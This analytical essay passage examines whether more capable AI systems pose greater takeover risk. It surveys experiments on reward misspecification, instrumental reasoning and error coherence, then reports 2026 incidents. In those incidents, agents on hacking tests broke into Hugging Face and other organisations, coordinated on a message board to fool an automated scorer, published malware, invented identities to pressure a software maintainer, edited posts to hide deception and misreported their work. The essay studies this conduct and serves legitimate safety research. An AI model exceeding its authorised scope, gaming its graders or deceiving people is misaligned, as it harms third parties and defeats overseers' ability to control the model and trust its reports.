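Turchin and Denkenberger estimate that the probability and seriousness of AI failures will peak between the first self-improving AI and the moment when one or more AI systems gain global power. They expect the danger to diminish after that, since they consider a late breakdown unlikely. This is compatible with the rising figures in the first table because they are estimating when new catastrophes will happen. After a system has taken over the world, there is no further takeover to fear, but people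 have already lost control. The estimate is a judgement rather than a calculation, as they leave the relative probabilities of their scenarios to future work.

### Understanding what people want

Greater capability might also make systems less likely to have dangerous goals. Thorstad cites the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who stressed in 2023 that language models consistently show a high degree of moral understanding. According to Thorstad, this makes the models much less prone to exploit a badly stated goal.

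Many of the best-known examples of exploited goals involve systems that understood almost nothing. Thorstad mentions an agent that was rewarded for seeing as few dry tomatoes as possible and learned to put a bucket over its head. Any recent language model could explain why a gardener wouldn't want this. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o about the game in which an agent hoarded keys and ignored the chests, it answered that hoarding keys would be a poor strategy because the game rewards opening chests. Much better models already existed when he asked, so his evidence about understanding has only become stronger.

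Better understanding would reduce the overall risk only if it made dangerous goals rarer faster than capability made takeovers more likely. In the illustration, raising the chance of success from 10% to 90% increases expected harm 81 times. The share of systems with goals that could lead them to attempt a takeover would have to fall below 1/81 of its original level for the total risk to fall. Raising the chance of success from 90% to 99% increases expected harm only 1.21 times, so an 18% fall in that share would be enough. Better understanding could therefore lower the total risk fairly easily once systems were already very powerful, but it would have to improve their goals enormously while they were becoming that powerful.

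Understanding an intention also doesn't guarantee acting on it. A con artist has to understand his victim's wishes very well to exploit them. In AISI's tests of hacking ability, a model has to find a hidden sequence of letters and numbers while following rules about how it may search. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its tests of this kind. Some models may have misread a rule, but misreading is a poor explanation for such a common pattern.

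A system's understanding of people still helps its designers, because they can't train it to aim at what people mean unless it can work out what that is. But a system that understands people well can also work out what its graders will notice. The effect on harm depends mainly on whether training rewards the system for doing what people meant or only for appearing to do it.

### What experiments show about training

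Experiments on older systems show what can happen when an agent gets better at exploiting its reward without understanding the purpose behind it. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in four simulated settings: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin doses for a patient with diabetes, and the video game Riverraid. They gave the agents nine flawed rewards and separately measured how well each agent did what its designers intended. They varied the agents' capability mainly by making their neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger.

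In five of the nine cases, the agents did worse by the true measure as they became more capable, and in four of those five the decline was sudden. For example, one agent controlled cars joining a busy motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks let the cars join, which slowed the others slightly. Larger networks stopped the joining cars altogether. The many cars already on the motorway then moved faster, which raised the average speed, but the stopped cars went nowhere, so the average journey became much longer.

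Some results were good. In Riverraid, the agents were rewarded for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true measure was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, passed more checkpoints and mostly earned higher scores, although some agents found a bug that kept the plane from moving. In the COVID case, the larger network imposed restrictions before many people were visibly ill, which kept both illness and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the reward left out the political cost of such early restrictions, but some people would call it good policy.

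None of these agents sought power, and the traffic controller had no information about why people were driving, so the experiments are weak evidence about the goals of modern language models. They are better evidence that a system can behave badly even when slightly weaker versions behaved well. Anyone who had tested only the smaller traffic-control networks would have concluded that the reward was safe.

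Researchers can test a language model more directly by asking how it would handle a threat of shutdown or a chance to deceive someone. In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues published InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 tasks designed to reveal instrumental reasoning. In one task, an AI system manages a small team with a five-day deadline. A team member falls ill on the first day, and the system must write a progress report for a boss who may replace it if he thinks the project will fail. Another AI model judges whether the answer shows signs of instrumental goals, such as hiding bad news to avoid being replaced.

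Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave the 76 tasks to 16 versions of one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at different points in training. The model showed instrumental reasoning in 25% of its responses after learning to imitate example answers, and in 38% after learning to favour one answer over the other in many pairs. The last stage was reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The share rose to 46% early in that stage, then fell to 12% in the finished model.

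If the training made the model better at reasoning, as its developers intended, then its instrumental reasoning fell as its capability rose for most of the last stage. Alparslan and colleagues suggest this happened because getting a sum right gives a model little incentive to acquire resources or avoid shutdown. This may not be true of agents that train on long tasks with access to tools, where extra resources would help.

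They also tested a larger model from the same family, with 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion. Its rate of instrumental reasoning also fell, from 36% after imitation to 22% at the end. The larger model's rate was higher than the smaller one's at both points, but with only 76 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

The measurements are not very reliable. A second AI judge agreed with the first on only 69% of answers on average, and on 55% at the peak. The tests also cut each answer off at 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. A version that had learned to think at greater length might sometimes have run out of space before it stated a plan, so the final figure may be too low. The tasks also measure what a model writes about an imaginary situation, which may differ from what it would do in a real one.

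### Whether errors become more coherent

A takeover requires many actions that all serve the same end. If capable systems mostly fail by behaving erratically, they may cause accidents but are unlikely to carry out such a plan. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by splitting models' errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from one try to the next, and variance is the part that changes. The paper calls the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". A model that gives the same wrong answer all 30 times it is asked a question has only bias and scores 0, while a score of 1 means that the model's mistakes have no consistent direction.

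The tests covered science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about AI safety. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3. On all the tasks, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When Hägele and colleagues compared several answers to the same question, the ones with longer reasoning were more erratic, though about equally accurate. The increase in incoherence was therefore not only because harder questions take longer.

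Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors became more coherent on easy questions, but stayed about as incoherent or became more so on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small neural networks learned to copy a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so the networks learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

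If this continues, long plans will often break down, which makes an attempt to gain power less likely to succeed. The paper concludes that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, error-incoherence measures only the share of a model's error that is incoherent, not the total amount. Suppose a model's total error falls from 40 to 10 while the incoherent share rises from 50% to 70%. Its consistent errors have fallen from 20 to 3, but each of those three could do far more damage if the model now runs something important.

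Averaging can also reduce some errors. When the researchers combined several of o4-mini's answers to each question, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers. They point out that this is often impractical in the real world, where an agent can't undo its actions. An agent could still compare several plans before acting, or have other copies check its work.

The largest limitation is that the tasks had clear right answers, and the researchers believe the models' training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They expect the opposite result where training rewards the wrong thing. A more capable model would then make fewer random errors and come closer to the wrong target, so bias would dominate, as it did with the cars on Pan's motorway.

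### GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor

On 28 September 2026, AISI published tests of whether models would attack targets outside their task. AISI ran the tests in a simulation, so no real systems were at risk, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack on other people's software in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed parts of the simulation were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed such an attack.

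Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when its own reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. This is a clearer case of understanding without restraint than the cheating described above, because Astra recognised a reason to doubt that anyone had agreed and still went ahead.

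The attack rates also qualify the findings about incoherence, because they show that a model can be inconsistent from one run to the next and still carry out a long, organised plan in some runs. If every run had posed the same task, variance would have made up 94% of Sol's squared error and 71% of Astra's. Astra, the more capable model, was therefore the more consistent of the two, but it still completed no attack in most of its runs.

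A completed attack requires both an attempt and a success, so the rise from 6.3% to 29.2% does not isolate the effect of capability on motive. The results would have been about the same if both models had attempted an attack in 30% of runs, with Sol succeeding in a fifth of its attempts and Astra in nearly all of them. However, AISI found that Astra engaged in more unauthorised attack activity generally, which suggests that it also tried more often.

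Sol and Astra differ in skill. OpenAI describes Astra as a significant advance on Sol in cybersecurity, and Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that success on a set of easy real-world hacking challenges rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra. But the models also differ in training. OpenAI changed the data Astra first learned from and how it graded the model during reinforcement learning, and it says these changes made Astra better aligned than Sol. The models dealt with people differently too, since neither Sol nor GPT-5.5 ever asked AISI for permission, as Astra did.

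OpenAI's tests suggest the opposite of AISI's. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a test of whether models exceed their authorised scope when a task is very hard or impossible. Without the safeguards used in released products, Sol exceeded its scope in 48% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI also found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour in Astra as in Sol when it simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks.

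Both sets of results could be accurate, because each test covers only some of the situations a model might face, and training that prevents overreach in one kind of task may not prevent it in another. A score of zero also doesn't prove that a behaviour never happens. A model that passes 100 independent trials could still have a true failure rate of about 3%. A model that realises it is being tested may behave better because it expects someone to check, or worse because it believes nothing real is at stake. AISI names this as the main limitation of its results.

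Together, these tests show that a newer, more capable model can behave better in one setting and be more dangerous in another, but they don't isolate the effect of capability. To do that, researchers would need to compare models that differ in skill but were otherwise trained the same way, or at least count attempts and successes separately.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's next model lends some support to the worry that AI systems overreach more as they become more useful. On the day AISI published its results, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task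 without checking with the user.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also improved at complex tasks and was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task was finished. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. The persistence that makes an agent useful may also lead it to look for ways around its restrictions.

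This doesn't show that the trade-off is unavoidable. OpenAI had claimed that GPT-6 Astra was more capable and better aligned than Sol, and did not yet know why GPT-6.1 Astra was worse. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company planned to look for the cause, keep the same underlying model for later versions, and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. Such training might fix the motive or teach the model to hide the behaviour the tests had caught.

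Holding back a model reduces expected harm only if testing finds the problem in time. Even then, it doesn't remove all of the risk, because developers also run unreleased models internally, sometimes with access to powerful tools. If developers release only the models that pass their tests, the models available to outsiders will also look safer than the full range that training produces.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public in November 2026. According to TRT Haber, OpenAI told reporters it had added stricter safeguards against dangerous hacking requests. Those safeguards address what users ask the model to do, which is a different problem from the one that kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market.

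## AI agents that exceeded their assigned tasks in 2026

Between April and July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the computer systems of several real organisations and tried to trick real people into running harmful code. The agents were all taking hacking tests, and the testers had not meant them to attack anything outside the tests. Unlike the simulated attacks in the last section, these attacks could do real damage, and investigators could often read the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked.

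### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents had instructions to use only that flaw and a warning that any other approach would fail.

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), analysed about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from their unauthorised message board. The agent that started the main board had decided that its own task was impossible and was asking for help. Many others were in the same position. According to OpenAI's technical report,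 no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

An agent that expects to fail has little to lose by cheating, so its success threshold is low. Hard tasks may also have given agents more time to find the board. OpenAI found that the longer agents worked, the more likely they were to join it.

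Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They could have passed by submitting it, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how a flag was obtained. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, in the hope of fooling it. They did most of the damage because they doubted that the answer they already had would be accepted. Bostrom's paperclip agent also keeps acting because it doubts that it has succeeded, but its doubt is tiny, while these agents thought they would probably fail.

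The researchers had an AI model sort the reasoning of 100 agents by motive, and an agent could have several motives. These agents had joined the attack around the hour when the most new agents joined.

| What the agent hoped for | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or computers that the group could share | 66 |
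| Whatever exploring might turn up | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the program it had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the sorting closely. OpenAI's account emphasizes the search for solutions more, but both accounts treat access to Hugging Face as a means to a modest goal, a passing score. The third row comes closest to Bostrom's thesis, because agents with many different tasks wanted the same general-purpose resources.

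The transcripts contradict Fortune's (2026) July report that the models may not have considered their work cheating. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's systems. Another refused to take part because it judged the attack malicious. A third avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. Such concerns rarely changed the agents' behavior much. Only a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents in the test ever used the board, but more than 90% of the 533 active on it around the start of the attack quickly joined in.

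The agents reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in an internal store of software packages. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and used them to get further in. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials for its internal systems and downloaded four private collections of code. One agent copied a few rows of private data into a public dataset. Along the way, the agents took over a computer that another organisation was renting from a cloud provider. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

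A much weaker system probably could not have done all this, because doing so required finding flaws that nobody had reported. Wijk and colleagues think the group also passed several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. When one agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server reveal its files, another repeated the attack and posted instructions, and hundreds more joined. Once a capable agent has found a way in, less capable agents may only need to copy it.

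Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. One that still had a very large budget reasoned that its utility might already be close to zero, so sacrificing itself was rational. This fits the argument that self-preservation is only an instrumental goal. It is harder to explain why an agent that could no longer pass its own task would care whether the others passed. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents wanted to help their "peers", and OpenAI had trained its models to work together in some settings.

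The attack slowed early on 12 July, when many agents, including the main organisers, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI did not link the break-in to its agents until 20 July, while investigating an alert about its own systems. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the unreleased research model behind most of the attack.

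### The organisations that Claude breached

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to review 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins at three organisations, involving six runs and three models.

In each case, Claude had to find a flag on another machine. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where to look. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environments.

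The most serious harm came from Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models. Its target was an invented company that happened to share its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one and broke into it. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but this never made it stop.

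A document in the simulation told employees to install software that didn't exist, so Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a harmful program under that name. Publishing it required an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number. Claude couldn't find a free number, so it tried several ways of getting money to pay for one. They all failed, but it eventually found an email provider that didn't require a number.

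The program was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company that Claude had never heard of. Claude took the company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems.

This is an unusually clear example of instrumental reasoning, since an agent that only had to find a flag looked for money. Its modest goal also limited the search, because Claude needed only enough money for a phone number and stopped looking when it no longer needed one. Anthropic found no evidence in any of these runs that a model was pursuing a goal of its own.

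A weaker system could probably have carried out many of these break-ins, because Claude used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords and pages that required no login. The detour through email addresses and phone numbers took persistence more than rare technical skill.

The third model, an unreleased research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped only after the break-in, when it recognized that the machine had no connection to the test and must be real. Because this was the newest of the three models, Anthropic suggests that more advanced models may respond better, but it cautions that three incidents are too few to be confident. The models also faced different scenarios, which limits the comparison.

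The registry automatically removed the program that Mythos 5 had published there. Anthropic halted all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it started the review. The earliest incidents dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins.

### Fake identities in AISI's tests

The UK's AISI also found that agents in its hacking tests had taken action against real people and organisations. It had asked seven models to break into simulated networks across 122 runs. It gave them internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, all between 25 and 28 July.

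Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. That agent's influence could therefore explain part of the difference between the two models.

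In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add harmful code to a publicly used software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one of the maintainers to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent files to real people, hoping that they or their AI coding assistants would run them.

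The assigned goal was again modest, and the agent sought access to other people's computers only because it might help. According to AISI, nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and the deception was a by-product of trying to finish the task. Gaining access this way also depends little on skill at finding software flaws, so a model that is poor at hacking but good at gaining people's trust might do better than Mythos 5 did.

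The attempts failed because people were careful. A maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected one of the agent's files opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but it says several attempts came close to succeeding and that the outcome depended on human vigilance. A more persuasive system might have succeeded, while a weaker one would probably have been easier to spot.

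AISI discovered the activity on 28 July, when its security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert. According to SC Media, it also suspended its staff's access to four models, including the two involved.

### Misconfiguration, misread scope or training

Anthropic and OpenAI interpret their own incidents differently. Anthropic considers its cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, which places more blame on how people set up the tests than on what the models were trying to do. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI considered the Hugging Face attack as much a failure of alignment as of security. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

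Mistakes in the set-up contributed to all three cases. If Claude's test machines had been offline, as Anthropic intended, it couldn't have used them to breach anyone's systems. If every ExploitGym task had been solvable, far fewer agents would have had a reason to look for a way to cheat. At AISI, some agents on the harder of two simulated networks received the instructions for the easier one, according to SC Media. AISI says some agents wrongly concluded there was no permitted solution.

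But AISI also saw agents misbehave in runs where they had the instructions they needed, which is good evidence that the mistake was only part of the cause there. The Anthropic cases support the same conclusion, because two models learned that their targets were real and only one of them stopped. A faulty set-up gives an agent an opportunity to misbehave, but its response also depends on its training and beliefs.

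Claude's beliefs explain much of what it did. It had been told to attack a simulated system and that it couldn't reach a real one. In Carlsmith's terms, an agent that attacks a real company because it thinks the company is part of an exercise has made a factual error, which doesn't show that its objectives are wrong. However, Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, and wrote that publishing the program would then be "NOT okay". It decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. An agent that wants to finish its task has a motive to accept weak evidence that nothing is real, so the goal may have contributed to the false belief.

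It is less clear whether AISI's agents misunderstood what they were allowed to do. The legal news service Pinsent Masons notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents what was forbidden on the internet, and AISI can't yet say to what extent they believed the scenario was fictional. The agent that edited its posts evidently expected a person to object to them, but an agent playing a hacker in a fictional exercise might have made the same edits.

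The idea that the agents misread the scope of their task doesn't explain the Hugging Face attack well, because many of them wrote that the attack was out of bounds. The best argument for this explanation is that agents on the board received requests and assignments from other agents, which they may have treated as instructions. But this wouldn't explain what the first agents did before other agents had given them assignments.

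According to OpenAI, the research model behind most of the attack had been trained in a way that encouraged high persistence. OpenAI reviewed that training and found that it had sometimes rewarded the model for going out of bounds. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post that showed a particular time, but the website gave it no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. This kind of probing became more common over the part of training that OpenAI examined.

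Agents had shown other signs of the behaviour before July. In May, agents that needed a missing file left each other notes in the same software store that later held the message board. In late June, agents gained administrator control of the store, and staff who looked into a related alert on 27 June decided the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warnings.

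Rewarding this behaviour could teach a model either to work out when access would be useful or to seek access whenever it is stuck. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help them and just hoped to find something useful, which looks at least partly like a habit. The arguments for instrumental convergence mostly concern agents that weigh up their options. Such an agent would stop seeking access when it was no longer useful, but one acting from habit might continue.

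The evidence about training comes from OpenAI's review of its own models, and it doesn't separate the effect of the rewards from that of growing capability, since both would have increased over the same period. In the other two cases, AISI lists persistence among the causes of its incident, and Anthropic says that Mythos 5 went to lengths that fell short of ideal behaviour, but neither traces this to particular rewards. Training is therefore the best-supported explanation of why so many of OpenAI's agents broke rules they understood. Most of the Anthropic incidents are explained by mistaken beliefs and an open connection, with Opus 4.7's decision to carry on as the main exception.

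### Limited harm and missing safeguards

None of these agents is known to have tried to gain lasting control over people. They broke smaller rules to pass a test. An agent's threshold for breaking a small rule can differ widely from its threshold for attempting a takeover, so the incidents are little evidence of when any of these agents would attempt one. The agreement between OpenAI and METR also did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

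The agents were also far from being able to take over. Mythos 5 couldn't pay for a phone number. OpenAI's agents depended on OpenAI's computers throughout the attack, which faded when many of their runs ended. When Hugging Face cancelled their credentials, some of the remaining agents waited for access to return or told the others that access was gone. People would expect stronger resistance from a system determined to keep its power.

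But the access the agents had gained could outlast them and give another system more power, even if they hadn't planned for a successor. On 19 July, agents running on another unreleased OpenAI model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to become administrators of the software store again. The next day, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created.

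All three tests ran without some of the safeguards in the developers' public products. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked what Claude did. In early experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that its standard product instructions and software could make its models more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems during ExploitGym. Ordinary users are therefore probably much less exposed to this behaviour than the incidents alone suggest.

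That is less reassuring for the developers' own computers, where unreleased models sometimes run without those safeguards. A hundredfold reduction may also overstate the protection when agents can communicate, because one agent that finds a way in can recruit hundreds of others.

The limited harm doesn't show that people could reliably catch a system that was trying to hide. OpenAI took a week to identify its agents as the attackers, and Anthropic took about three months to discover its earliest incidents. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale tests of falsified records in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. In the cases they saw, the agents wanted to mislead the automated scorer, not a human, but agents could use similar methods against human investigators. The researchers also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models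 that had taken part in the attack. They didn't notice it lying to them, but they weren't confident they would have.
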